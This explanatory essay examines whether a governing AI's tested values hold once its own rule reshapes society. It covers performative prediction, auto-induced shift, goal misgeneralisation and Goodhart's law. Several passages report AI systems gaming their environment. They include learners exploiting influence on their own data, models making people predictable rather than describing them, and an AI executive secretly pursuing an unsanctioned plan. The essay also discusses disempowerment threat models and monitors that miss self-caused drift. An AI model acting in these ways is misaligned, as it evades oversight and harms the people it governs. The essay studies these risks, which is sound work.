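# A governing AI that changes society beyond the conditions its values were tested in

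## What is the concern about an AI that governs and changes society?

An AI with wide authority over a society would change that society. Even if its values stayed the same, they could begin to lead to bad decisions, because people could only have tested them in the society that existed before the AI took charge.

The concern is that even if a governing AI's values passed every check anyone thought to run, the AI would soon change the conditions in which those checks were made. A governing AI is an AI system that makes policy for a society across many areas of life, or that effectively decides policy while people formally approve it. The concern belongs to AI alignment, which the survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes as the research field that aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Much of the field deals with the earlier problem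 of getting the right values into a system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want.

No AI appears to govern a society in late 2026, though two governments have given AI systems official roles. Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is software that the government created to fight corruption in public procurement. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul provisions of the presidential decrees behind the appointment, and the court refused on October 8, 2026, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The judges also held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that the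 case involved no specific constitutional office-holder, which makes Diella a minister in name only. In November Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a second procurement assistant, Gjoni, and promised that bidders could check the process by hand and that people would still make the decisions, according to Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin që do të ketë*. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help to draft and amend its laws, and it has since launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet, which Al Amir described in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. A new federal decree-law bars AI from replacing public authorities or deciding in their place, and it requires a person to review the decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI systems produce, as The National reported on December 8 in *UAE issues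 new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

So people formally make the final decision in both countries, but practice may differ. An official who approves forty machine recommendations an hour is probably not deciding much, and a system can come to govern in effect without any law giving it that power.

### The terms

A learner driver can illustrate most of the terms. She takes all her lessons in one flat town between May and August. The streets, traffic and weather she meets there are her training distribution, which means the range of situations a system learns from and how often each one occurs. The frequencies matter because one wet lesson in forty teaches her very little about rain.

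An examiner watches a learner driver for forty minutes on the streets where she practiced, and passes her. He has validated her driving, which means he tried it on a sample of situations and found it acceptable there. In January she meets black ice, which the test didn't cover, though her certificate is still genuine. The difference between the situations a system learned from and those it later meets is called distribution shift.

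A driver who is late for work gets stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Whether she hangs back or squeezes past shows how she ranks punctuality against the cyclist's safety. That ranking reflects her values and has little to do with how well she steers. An AI's values are likewise the standards by which it ranks actions and outcomes, as shown by its choices. This definition takes no position on whether the AI has feelings or convictions.

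A navigation app can change traffic in a way that a single driver can't. If it sends ten thousand drivers down a street because the street is quiet, the street becomes busy and the app's traffic map is out of date. Distribution shift caused by a system's own actions is called self-caused shift, or "auto-induced" or "endogenous" shift in some of the literature. A governing AI would be in the same position as the app, but it would be changing schools, wages and family life instead of traffic.

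### The argument in premises

1. People checked the AI's values on a limited range of conditions, all of them from the society that existed before its rule. The section "Can the values be checked before society has changed?" tests whether better methods could widen that range enough.
2. Wide authority changes those conditions. "How does an AI's own rule change the situations it must judge?" sets out the mechanism, and "What happened when policies and models changed what they were fitted to?" looks for it in the historical record.
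3. A check on the old conditions is weak evidence about the new ones. "Why can unchanged values give bad answers in a changed society?" tests this in theory, and "Do the values of current AI models hold up in unfamiliar conditions?" tests it by experiment.
4. Errors that an AI makes with wide authority are large and may be hard to reverse. This depends on whether anyone would notice and could act, which is the matter of "Who can judge the results if people's values have changed too?", "Could a governing AI notice unfamiliar conditions and act more cautiously?" and "Do human rulers face the same problem, and would limits on AI authority help?"

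If all four hold, a good record before the AI takes power is a poor reason to expect good government afterwards, and relying on it could do great harm. This conclusion is about how much assurance a check can give, and it leaves open whether the AI will govern badly. Values that nobody has tested in a new society may still work well in it.

Some premises of this concern are more secure than others. It is close to a truism that the checks cover a limited range of conditions. Developers mostly test present systems in conversations and set tasks, where the system has no authority over anybody, so the tests leave out the condition that matters most, which is easy to miss. It is also hard to deny that authority changes conditions, since most policy is meant to change them. How much would change is less certain. A cautious AI, or one with a narrow remit, might change fairly little.

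Most of the disagreement is about the claim that old checks are weak evidence about new conditions. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify that a system has a given alignment property across an open-ended range of inputs. As Großmann notes, such results concern the worst case. They rule out a general procedure for guaranteeing good behaviour, but nobody has such a guarantee for human officials either. A learner driver who hangs back behind a cyclist in July will very likely do the same in January. To support the claim, its defenders have to show that a governing AI would change society in ways that would alter its rankings, and that the old checks could not have revealed this sensitivity.

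An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows that a clean test record can hide a difference between an AI's goal and the one its designers intended. The agent learns to run through a level and collect a coin, which during training always lies at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Ji and colleagues use the case to explain goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps the abilities it acquired in training but pursues a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. The reward for collecting coins was correct throughout. But getting the coin and getting to the end required the same moves in every training level, so more tests with the coin at the end could not have told the two goals apart. Moving the coin revealed the agent's goal without changing it. This one experiment doesn't show how often such a difference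 would occur in a system that had learned from a large part of human writing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) helps in assessing whether a governing AI's errors would be hard to reverse. It describes a slow route to what it calls permanent human disempowerment, in which consequential authority passes to AI, people lose their meaningful say in events, and then they lose the realistic means of getting it back. The paper stresses that each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not establish the endpoint, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper also notes that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models. A bad idea in one town hall harms one town, and neighbouring towns can see the harm and avoid the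 idea, but if every ministry relies on the same model, there may be no separate case to compare with.

The same paper describes a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can bring about and what people and institutions can together understand, constrain and interrupt. It acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the term is shorthand rather than a measurement. In government, the gap can widen without any change in the AI if officials lose the skills and offices that let them overrule it.

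### Three failures that look alike from outside

When an AI government does harm, the harm alone does not show what went wrong. Großmann illustrates the general problem with an imaginary AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, anyone judging only by outcomes would have to call that AI misaligned, even though it did what people wanted given everything known at the time. Negligence law avoids this by judging an act on what could have been known beforehand. With a governing AI, at least three different failures can produce the same bad result, and each needs a different fix.

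Suppose a governing AI runs care for the elderly. Its developers checked that it prefers arrangements that old people say they are content with, and they approved of that standard. The AI then replaces most family care with attentive machines.

In one version of the story, years of further training on budget figures make the AI prefer cheap care to care that residents like. This change in the AI's own standards is called value drift.

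In another version, the standards do not change, but the AI expects families to visit more often once they have no chores to do. They visit less often, and the residents are miserable. The error here is in the AI's world model, its account of what each action leads to in each situation.

In the remaining version, the AI correctly predicts that visits will almost stop and that the residents, with charming machines for company, will report more contentment than before. It ranks this outcome above the old arrangement by the same standard that passed the checks. In the old society, contented old people mostly had family around them, so nobody who approved the standard had to decide whether contentment without family was what they meant. Many people would think the outcome bad, but some would not. A later section takes up the difficult question of who is entitled to decide.

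The concern about a governing AI is this last kind of case, in which the AI predicts outcomes correctly but its unchanged values rank the new outcomes badly. This case is also the hardest to detect, because the system passes audits for both value drift and misprediction. An auditor can check for value drift by rerunning old test cases and comparing the answers, and for misprediction by comparing forecasts with events.

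An AI that ranks outcomes badly in a changed society will often mispredict them too, because it learned its world model from the same earlier society in which people checked its values. Großmann gives an example of how judgements of harm depend on facts about the world. An AI helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless on present knowledge. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now serve an attacker, although the standard "do no harm" has not changed. When both failures occur together, the wrong forecast is easier to see, so engineers may repair it and leave the ranking unexamined.

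A sceptic can question this distinction. If the AI had cared about the residents' good rather than their reported contentment, perhaps it could only have made factual mistakes about what is good for them. This objection has force against crude standards such as reported contentment, but it works in general only if "their good" has a settled meaning in a society unlike any in which people have used the phrase.

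### Change that would have come anyway

Societies also change for reasons unrelated to who governs them, such as aging populations, epidemics, and inventions from other countries. Values that people tested before an epidemic are as untested in the society after it as they would be after a reform. A governing AI would therefore face some distribution shift even if it did nothing.

The social change that a governing AI causes is the difference between society under its rule and society as it would have been without the AI, and nobody can observe the latter. If the birth rate falls for ten years under an AI government after falling for thirty years before it, nobody can tell from the figures alone how much of the decline the AI caused. A human government would also have had its own effects. Separating the AI's effects from other changes still matters for remedies, because limiting an AI's authority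 can reduce only the change that the AI causes.

Flaws in a governing AI's values can also influence which unfamiliar conditions it faces, whereas a driver's weaknesses don't affect where ice forms on the roads. The AI chooses among possible futures by ranking them, so it will tend to bring about the ones that rank highly by its standards. Some of those futures will deserve their rank, but others will rank highly because the standards are flawed. The new conditions may therefore include more cases in which the AI's values go wrong than a random sample of unfamiliar conditions would.

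## How does an AI's own rule change the situations it must judge?

A governing AI's measures can change the cases it has to judge. They affect society directly, people adapt to them, and over time they lead to new technologies and institutions.

A measure's direct effect is usually its purpose. Some school districts in the United States use a model to predict each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with poor chances. If the help works, many of the pupils whom the model marks as likely dropouts will graduate, and the old link between pupils' records and their outcomes will weaken. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) discusses this case and others in which people adapt. Loan applicants may change their payment patterns once they know that a bank's model uses them. A family may buy books after learning that a model of student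 success counts the books at home, and a school can then infer less from that number. People may also adapt without trying to game a rule, like the drivers who crowd the navigation app's quiet street on their way home.

New technologies and institutions take longer to appear. Twenty years after the governing AI from the previous section replaces family care with attentive machines, firms might sell insurance against the loss of a machine, residents might leave their houses to the company that runs it, and a court might have to decide whether a machine can testify to what a dead resident wanted. Direct effects and adaptation often change how frequently familiar situations occur, but new institutions create situations that a tester in the old society would have struggled even to describe.

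### Performative prediction

The mathematical study of models that alter their own data is called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduce it in *Performative Prediction* with a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed source, and the task is to find the model with the lowest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a map. For each model, written θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of cases that results once people act on that model's predictions. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that it brings about:

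PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is a case, such as a borrower's financial details and whether the borrower defaulted. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Because θ appears in two places, a designer who adjusts the model to reduce its errors also changes the cases it will face.

Suppose that 10,000 people move to a city each year, and an AI trained on the records forecasts that 10,000 will come next year. The city builds homes and roads for that many people, but the building attracts extra arrivals equal to half the forecast, so 15,000 come. If nobody updates the model, its forecast will be 5,000 too low every year, although it would have passed any test on the old records.

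If the AI refits its forecast to the latest figure each year, it forecasts 15,000 next, and 17,500 people come. The gap halves each time, and the forecast approaches 20,000. At that level the building attracts 10,000 extra people, the total is 20,000, and the forecast is correct. In general, each refit sets the new forecast to 10 + aθ (in thousands), where θ is the last forecast and *a* is the factor by which the forecast feeds back. The outcome depends on *a*:

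| Factor *a* | Successive forecasts, in thousands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | rises by 10 every time |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | rises faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | alternates for ever |

A negative factor describes a forecast that puts people off, as when a warning of crowds keeps visitors at home.

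Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. They call the map from models to data distributions ε-sensitive if changing the model moves the distribution by at most ε times the size of the change. Repeated refitting converges if ε is below γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how fast its slope can change. At or above that threshold, refitting can fail to converge. For squared error, the usual loss for a forecast like the city's, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1, as in the table. In their simulation of credit scoring, where applicants altered their details to look safer, refitting settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

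The factor can be read as how much authority an AI has, although Perdomo and colleagues write about predictive models, not government. A forecast that everybody ignores has a factor of zero, and one that directs a city's whole building budget may have a large one. On this reading, more authority increases the error of a model that nobody updates, and beyond some point updating stops helping. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a related idea, performative power, which measures how far a firm can influence people's behaviour.

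But authority and sensitivity do not always go together. A ruler with complete legal power may barely affect the birth rate, while a rumour from someone powerless can start a bank run. The factor also differs by quantity, so the same AI might have a factor of 0.1 for school attendance and 1.3 for house prices.

### Stable and optimal models

A forecast of 20,000 is performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the data it produces, so refitting doesn't change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. In the city, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 20,000, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ.

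Here is their example with numbers filled in. Red coins land heads 60% of the time and blue coins 40%, as long as nobody makes predictions. A model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ for red and ½ − θ for blue, and its predictions add a quarter of θ to each coin's real bias. Refitting settles at θ = 0.133, where the model predicts heads for red coins 63.3% of the time and is exactly right. Yet θ = 0.2 gives a lower average squared error, 0.230 against 0.232, even though the model then predicts 70% for red coins when the true figure is 65%. The error is lower because the exaggerated predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

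The difference is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must be close when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. When sensitivity is high, they can be far apart, and a system that minimizes error on its own results may do better by making people predictable than by describing them correctly.

### Could the AI allow for its own effects?

An AI that knew the factor in advance could forecast 20,000 at once and avoid years of error. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) examines when a model that sorts cases into two classes can learn to account for the shift it causes, using only data from before its deployment. This is impossible if the shift can take any form. It becomes possible if the designer knows the form, for instance that a gloomy diagnosis raises a patient's chance of getting worse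 by a known linear rule. The analysis also covers rules that the designer knows only approximately.

This answers part of the concern. Old data can be enough if someone already understands how society will respond, as someone probably does for a new parking charge. The form of the response is much harder to know when a measure will eventually produce new institutions.

The basic theory also leaves out two features of real societies. The first is memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the environment in the theory responds to each model as though it were the first one deployed. If the city's AI went back to forecasting 10,000, the theory would again predict 15,000 arrivals, even with homes for 20,000 already built. Later researchers have added memory to the theory. The second is the appearance of new kinds of case. The map D(θ) assigns probabilities over a set of possible cases that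 the theorist fixes at the start, so it can represent more or fewer defaults but not a type of contract that nobody has invented yet.

### Long sequences of decisions

Governing involves long chains of decisions, each of which affects the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies what happens when a learner copies an expert through such a chain. For example, an AI might learn to govern from the records of well-run towns. After its first bad decision, it would be running a town that no good mayor would have produced, and the records would contain little about what to do there. It would then be more likely to make another bad decision, which would make the town even less like those in the records.

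Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the resulting bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. T is squared because the learner might go wrong at any of T steps, and each mistake might spoil up to T steps.

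If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, an error rate of 0.001 would produce 0.1 expected mistakes over 100 steps. The worst-case bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as many. Ross and colleagues also quote a formula for sequences in which one slip can make every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. For the same numbers, it gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, so some simple problems come within a factor of about two of the bound.

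In many problems, mistakes compound much less. If an expert could recover from any of the learner's mistakes within a few steps, and the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra error grows only in proportion to the number of decisions, T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that under certain conditions the supposed disadvantage of plain imitation need not grow with the length of the sequence. Government involves both mistakes that can be corrected quickly and mistakes that are hard to reverse. A council can drop a bad parking charge the following year, but it cannot easily restore a demolished neighbourhood or a trade whose last practitioners have retired.

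Ross and colleagues also proposed a training method, DAgger, to address this problem. The learner acts, an expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. They found that it outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The method needs an expert who knows what to do in those situations, as a good driver does when a car is halfway off the road. Nobody has experience of governing a society that has lived under an AI for thirty years.

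### Shifts that a system gains from, and side effects

An AI might change society because the change improves its score, or as a side effect of doing something else. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built experiments to find out when a learner starts to exploit the changes it causes. They stress that such changes are often good. For example, a collision alarm that works well reduces the number of collisions, which changes its own data in the way its designers wanted.

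In each of their simplest tests, the learner can do well either as intended or by changing its environment. In one test, the learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the right answer is always zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to count only points from the current round, so it should always defect. An agent that learns to cooperate is exploiting its influence on its own future.

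Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and learners in large populations often failed, especially when replacement was frequent. The scoring rule had not changed, but selection favoured learners whose earlier behaviour had made their present task easier. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs without this selection, but only from a starting point the researchers had chosen. From ordinary starting points, it always learned to defect.

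A third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues had built this shift into the simulation to test how much selection would add to it. They ran 20 learners in each of 20 trials, with and without population-based training. Selection made predictions accurate sooner, and it made the readership and the readers' interests change faster. When learners were equally accurate, the selected ones caused more shift than ordinary ones above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that a learner must be fairly competent before it can benefit from causing shift. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the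 simple tests but not in the news service.

These toy environments provide little evidence of how often a large modern system would behave like this. The more relevant result for a governing AI is that the ordinary learners in the news service also changed their readers, because recommending articles changes readers whether or not the recommender gains from it. Krueger and colleagues likewise note that their remedy, hiding an incentive from a learner, does not prevent the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally.

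The concern arises even if the AI changes society only as a side effect of governing. An AI that sought changes to make its own record look better would be worse, but removing that incentive would not stop its schools, taxes and hospitals from changing the people it governs.

### Self-caused change mixed with outside change

Outside events change a society at the same time as its government does. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this as a mixture:

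D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model. P_t is the part the model does not affect, though this part may change over time for other reasons. The weight α_t, between 0 and 1, is P_t's share of the data at time t.

Data from people who don't respond to the forecast can keep refitting stable. In the city with a factor of 1.2, refitting made the forecast grow without limit. If half the data came from a population that ignored the forecast and kept its mean at 10, the combined factor would be 0.6, and the forecast would settle at 25. Lee and Zrnic prove the general result that a larger share of such outside data lets refitting cope with a stronger response. If the factor stands for authority, an AI with influence over almost everyone would have almost no outside data to stabilize it.

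The part of the data outside the model's influence can also make matters worse. Lee and Zrnic ran an experiment on credit records from 30,000 people, with simulated borrowers who altered whatever details they could. When the outside part varied randomly, refitting kept closer to the stable model if the outside share shrank quickly. A slower decline worked better when the outside part stayed fixed, and the best results then came from data entirely outside the model's influence.

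Lee and Zrnic chose the shares themselves, so they knew which part was which. A government sees only the total, yet the right response depends on the cause. If arrivals in the city rise from 10,000 to 15,000, building less would bring the number down if new building attracted the extra people, but it would leave 5,000 people without homes if they came because a factory in the next region closed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies changes in data by their causes as well as their statistical pattern, to help engineers explain why a model is failing.

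Experiments can sometimes separate the two sources of change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, found that standard drift detectors can register a change in the data but cannot show whether the model caused it. Their test replaces some of the model's predictions with a preset checkerboard pattern of labels and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If cases become more common wherever they receive a particular label, the predictions are probably influencing the data.

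The test worked well on simulated data, with a false alarm rate between 0 and 20%. It became much less reliable when sudden outside shocks came more often than the labels swapped. It also failed on a set of credit card records in which the rarer class made up only 0.172% of cases. The researchers had to add the feedback to their data artificially, because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed self-caused drift.

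The test also requires deliberate mistakes. A website can show some visitors the wrong advertisement, but a government would have trouble defending a decision to deny pensions to randomly chosen people to measure its own influence. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that the test must also run before the model and its environment settle down, because afterwards the data stop changing and there is no drift to detect. One standard detector, which raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, missed the self-caused drift in every setting they tried, since feedback can leave errors unchanged or even reduce them. An AI government could therefore transform a society while its forecasts became more accurate, and people who monitored only the forecasts would not notice the problem.

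### Accurate predictions and bad outcomes

Results on performative prediction concern predictive loss, and a low loss does not show that a system's values are right. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as the model predicted. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

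The mathematics can include values to some extent because, as *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out, a loss can reward favourable outcomes as well as accuracy. The hospital could use a loss that penalises each death, and a model that discouraged doctors from treating patients would then score badly. But somebody has to write that loss, and the theory takes it as given. D(θ) changes with the model while ℓ stays the same, so a proof that a model minimises ℓ cannot show whether ℓ still ranks outcomes sensibly in the society the model has produced.

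Refitting does not solve this either. The city's AI can correct its forecast each year by comparing it with the actual number of arrivals. But no such count shows whether contented old people without visitors are better off than lonelier ones with families. The AI could ask people, but their values may have changed too.

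## Why can unchanged values give bad answers in a changed society?

Values depend on concepts such as "death", "need" and "family", and a concept that works well in one society can give bad answers in another. Suppose someone builds a police AI to arrest killers and teaches it that a person dies when the heart stops. For most of history this was a good test, because when a heart stopped, consciousness ended for good and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and replace it. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, point out that the AI would now arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

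The AI's values have not changed, and it may predict the outcome of every operation correctly. The only change is that a stopped heart no longer comes with the other signs of death. People responded by adopting brain death as the general definition of death, and they would have to change the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the paper, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features that usually identify a concept stop occurring together in a new environment. Franklin and colleagues think this can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because such concepts refer to sets of features that tend to occur together.

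Some changes hardly make a concept harder to apply. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car, to changes in people's whole account of what exists, after which it may be very unclear how an old concept applies. A governing AI that made a society richer and otherwise left it alone might stay near the easy end.

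### How many rules fit the old cases?

A heartbeat, consciousness and brain function are three signs of life. Each can be present or absent at a given moment, which makes eight combinations. To simplify a little, doctors in the past had to judge only two of these, all three present and all three absent. A rule for telling the living from the dead has to label all eight. The old cases fix two labels and leave six open, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit every old case. For each new combination, 32 of these rules give the answer "alive" and 32 give "dead".

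Many of these rules are absurd. Under some, a dead person would come back to life by losing consciousness. If we require that losing another function never makes a dead person alive, 18 rules remain, and even a million more deaths of the old kind wouldn't rule out any of them.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that far more predictors fit a finite sample than are right about the world. Training selects one of them and tends to favour simple features. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical system that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs. Researchers found that it was recognising chest drains, which doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

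It is hard to list the possible readings of a concept and check each one before knowing which distinctions will matter. Armstrong illustrates this with a task in which every image shows either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit is enough to sort the images, so there are really hundreds of features. Later images determine which of these features need to be distinguished. If a zero appears above a one, the difference between the top and bottom digits matters. If the left half of one digit appears next to the right half of another, the difference between left and right halves matters. Similarly, testers would need to distinguish the features of "need" or "family" that no longer occur together in the new society, but they would be working before that society existed.

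Armstrong is still fairly hopeful. An AI that learned from videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos. But the existence of real people who are sometimes happy also explains the videos quite well, and any system with a decent understanding of the world could find that explanation. Armstrong strongly believes, though he says he hasn't proved it, that the interpretation people want usually ranks near the top of the possible ones. If so, an AI would have to choose among a handful of sensible interpretations instead of billions of absurd ones. That can still be hard, because sensible interpretations can lead to very different societies.

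### An income rule after automation

An AI administration might divide a town's income by the value "meet need and reward contribution". In a simple case, the town has four adults and 200 credits a month. The AI divides half the money by need, giving 30 credits each to Ben, who has children, and Dov, who is too ill to work, and 20 each to Ana and Carla. It divides the other half by contribution, which has at least two readings. On the output reading, contribution is a person's share of everything the town produces. On the effort reading, it is a person's share of the hours that people spend on useful work.

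When people check the AI's values, everyone produces about the same amount per hour of work. Ana does 40 of the town's 100 working hours and produces 40% of its output, so either reading gives her 40 credits on top of her 20 for need. Then the administration automates the buses and the hospital, as most people wanted. Carla looks after the machines, and Ana and Ben find useful unpaid work.

| Person | Work before | Income before, on either reading | Work after | Income after, output reading | Income after, effort reading |
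|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Drives a bus, 40 hours | 60 | Visits lonely neighbours, 45 hours | 20 | 65 |
| Ben | Nurses patients, 40 hours | 70 | Runs a youth club, 45 hours | 30 | 75 |
| Carla | Repairs machines, 20 hours | 40 | Looks after the machines, 10 hours | 120 | 30 |
| Dov | Too ill to work | 30 | Too ill to work | 30 | 30 |

If contribution means output, Carla gets the whole half set aside for contribution, because the machines she looks after make everything the town sells. She ends up with four times as much as anyone else. If contribution means effort, she gets no more than Dov, and Ana and Ben are paid the most. The AI could pass audits for both value drift and misprediction whichever meaning it had learned.

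The administration could also reward what people contributed over their working lives, another reading that fits the old record. It would then keep paying the old incomes of 60, 70, 40 and 30. This would work until the first generation that had never had jobs grew up and received nothing for contribution.

People could disagree about which result is bad. Some would defend Carla's 120 credits because the town depends on her machines, and others would say that rewarding contribution makes little sense once most work is gone. The people who approved the value never had to choose, because every choice gave the same incomes at the time.

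Societies have always had unpaid carers and rich heirs, so a careful tester could have used these cases to separate output from effort long before automation. But societies often handle them with special arrangements, such as an allowance for carers or a tax on inheritance. A tester could approve the general rule and the exceptions without noticing that the rule would work badly if almost everyone became an exception.

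### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply?

Much of the writing on this problem uses Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the ways this can happen, using G for the true goal and M for the measure used as its proxy. For a governing AI, G would be what people meant by a value, and M would be the standard the AI applies.

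In extremal Goodhart, choosing states with a high metric M leads to states where the old relation between M and the goal G no longer holds. This can happen because people fitted too simple a relation to ordinary cases. Suppose an old person who spends *h* hours a day with an attentive machine gains *h* − 0.1*h*² units of good. In a society where nobody spends more than an hour a day with such a machine, the rule "each hour does one unit of good" is nearly right, since one hour does 0.9 units. An AI that used this rule and raised the time to 12 hours a day would expect 12 units of good but cause 2.4 units of harm.

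It can also happen because the relation itself differs from one region to another, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their model is:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Someone who has only seen cases below a certain threshold can learn the relation there perfectly and still be wrong above it. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

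Failures at extreme values require strong optimisation, a determined search for whatever scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise argues that typical results avoid these failures, which it calls extremal Goodhart, and that optimising too hard leads away from what is typical. An AI that stopped at two hours of machine company a day would have done some good.

Manheim and Garrabrant assume that selecting for a high M also moves a system into the new regime. But the relation would change just as much if something else moved the system there, so a changed society is enough to cause this kind of failure. In the town, nobody pushed a contribution score to an extreme. The administration automated some jobs for ordinary reasons and then applied its old rule to the residents.

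Manheim and Garrabrant's category of causal Goodhart, in which a regulator's own action changes the relation it relied on, is closer to the case of a governing AI. For example, a planner uses wind speed measurements to decide where to put windmills, and enough windmills change the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even when the regulator was certain about the original relation and understood it correctly.

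The difference matters because much of the advice is about limiting optimisation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the paper finds only a very weak Goodhart effect. If ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that, among the top-scoring options, a higher M goes with a lower G. An AI that searched through a million plans would then mostly find the ones it had overrated most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to distinguish cases where hard optimisation does harm from cases where it still helps. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation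 on principle.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is less worried about extremes. He argues that a concept only has to withstand the amount of optimisation an AI applies to it, and that it helps if the AI is honest without trying to be as honest as possible. His argument seems right for the old person with 12 hours of machine company, but it doesn't help Ana, who loses her job and perhaps her income under an administration that never tried to maximise anything.

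### The chief executive and the teddy bears

In the town, people could at least recognise the competing readings and argue about them. Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a case where people may have no ready view. A company trains an AI chief executive on examples of good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. Armstrong assumes that the obvious disasters, such as the AI hacking the stock ticker, don't happen. Instead, the AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue.

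The AI hands out prototype teddies at the annual shareholders' meeting. The public dislikes them, the government bans making more, and the company closes for good, so the shareholders own the only ones in existence. The teddies turn out to be kind listeners and very good at running their owners' social media accounts, and the shareholders gain popularity and status, all as the AI had planned from the start.

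Armstrong finds two kinds of splintering in the story. In the first, the AI was supposed to raise the share price, but it found a way to benefit shareholders while the price fell to zero. People can assess this surprising result with familiar methods, by estimating what the teddies are worth to their owners and comparing that with the lost shares. The second concerns whether it was right to make the teddies, which few people have thought about and the AI's designers had not considered. Armstrong is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but he notes that people already keep less sentient beings as pets. He would want to know whether the teddies suffer and what they prefer, and he thinks he could decide either way.

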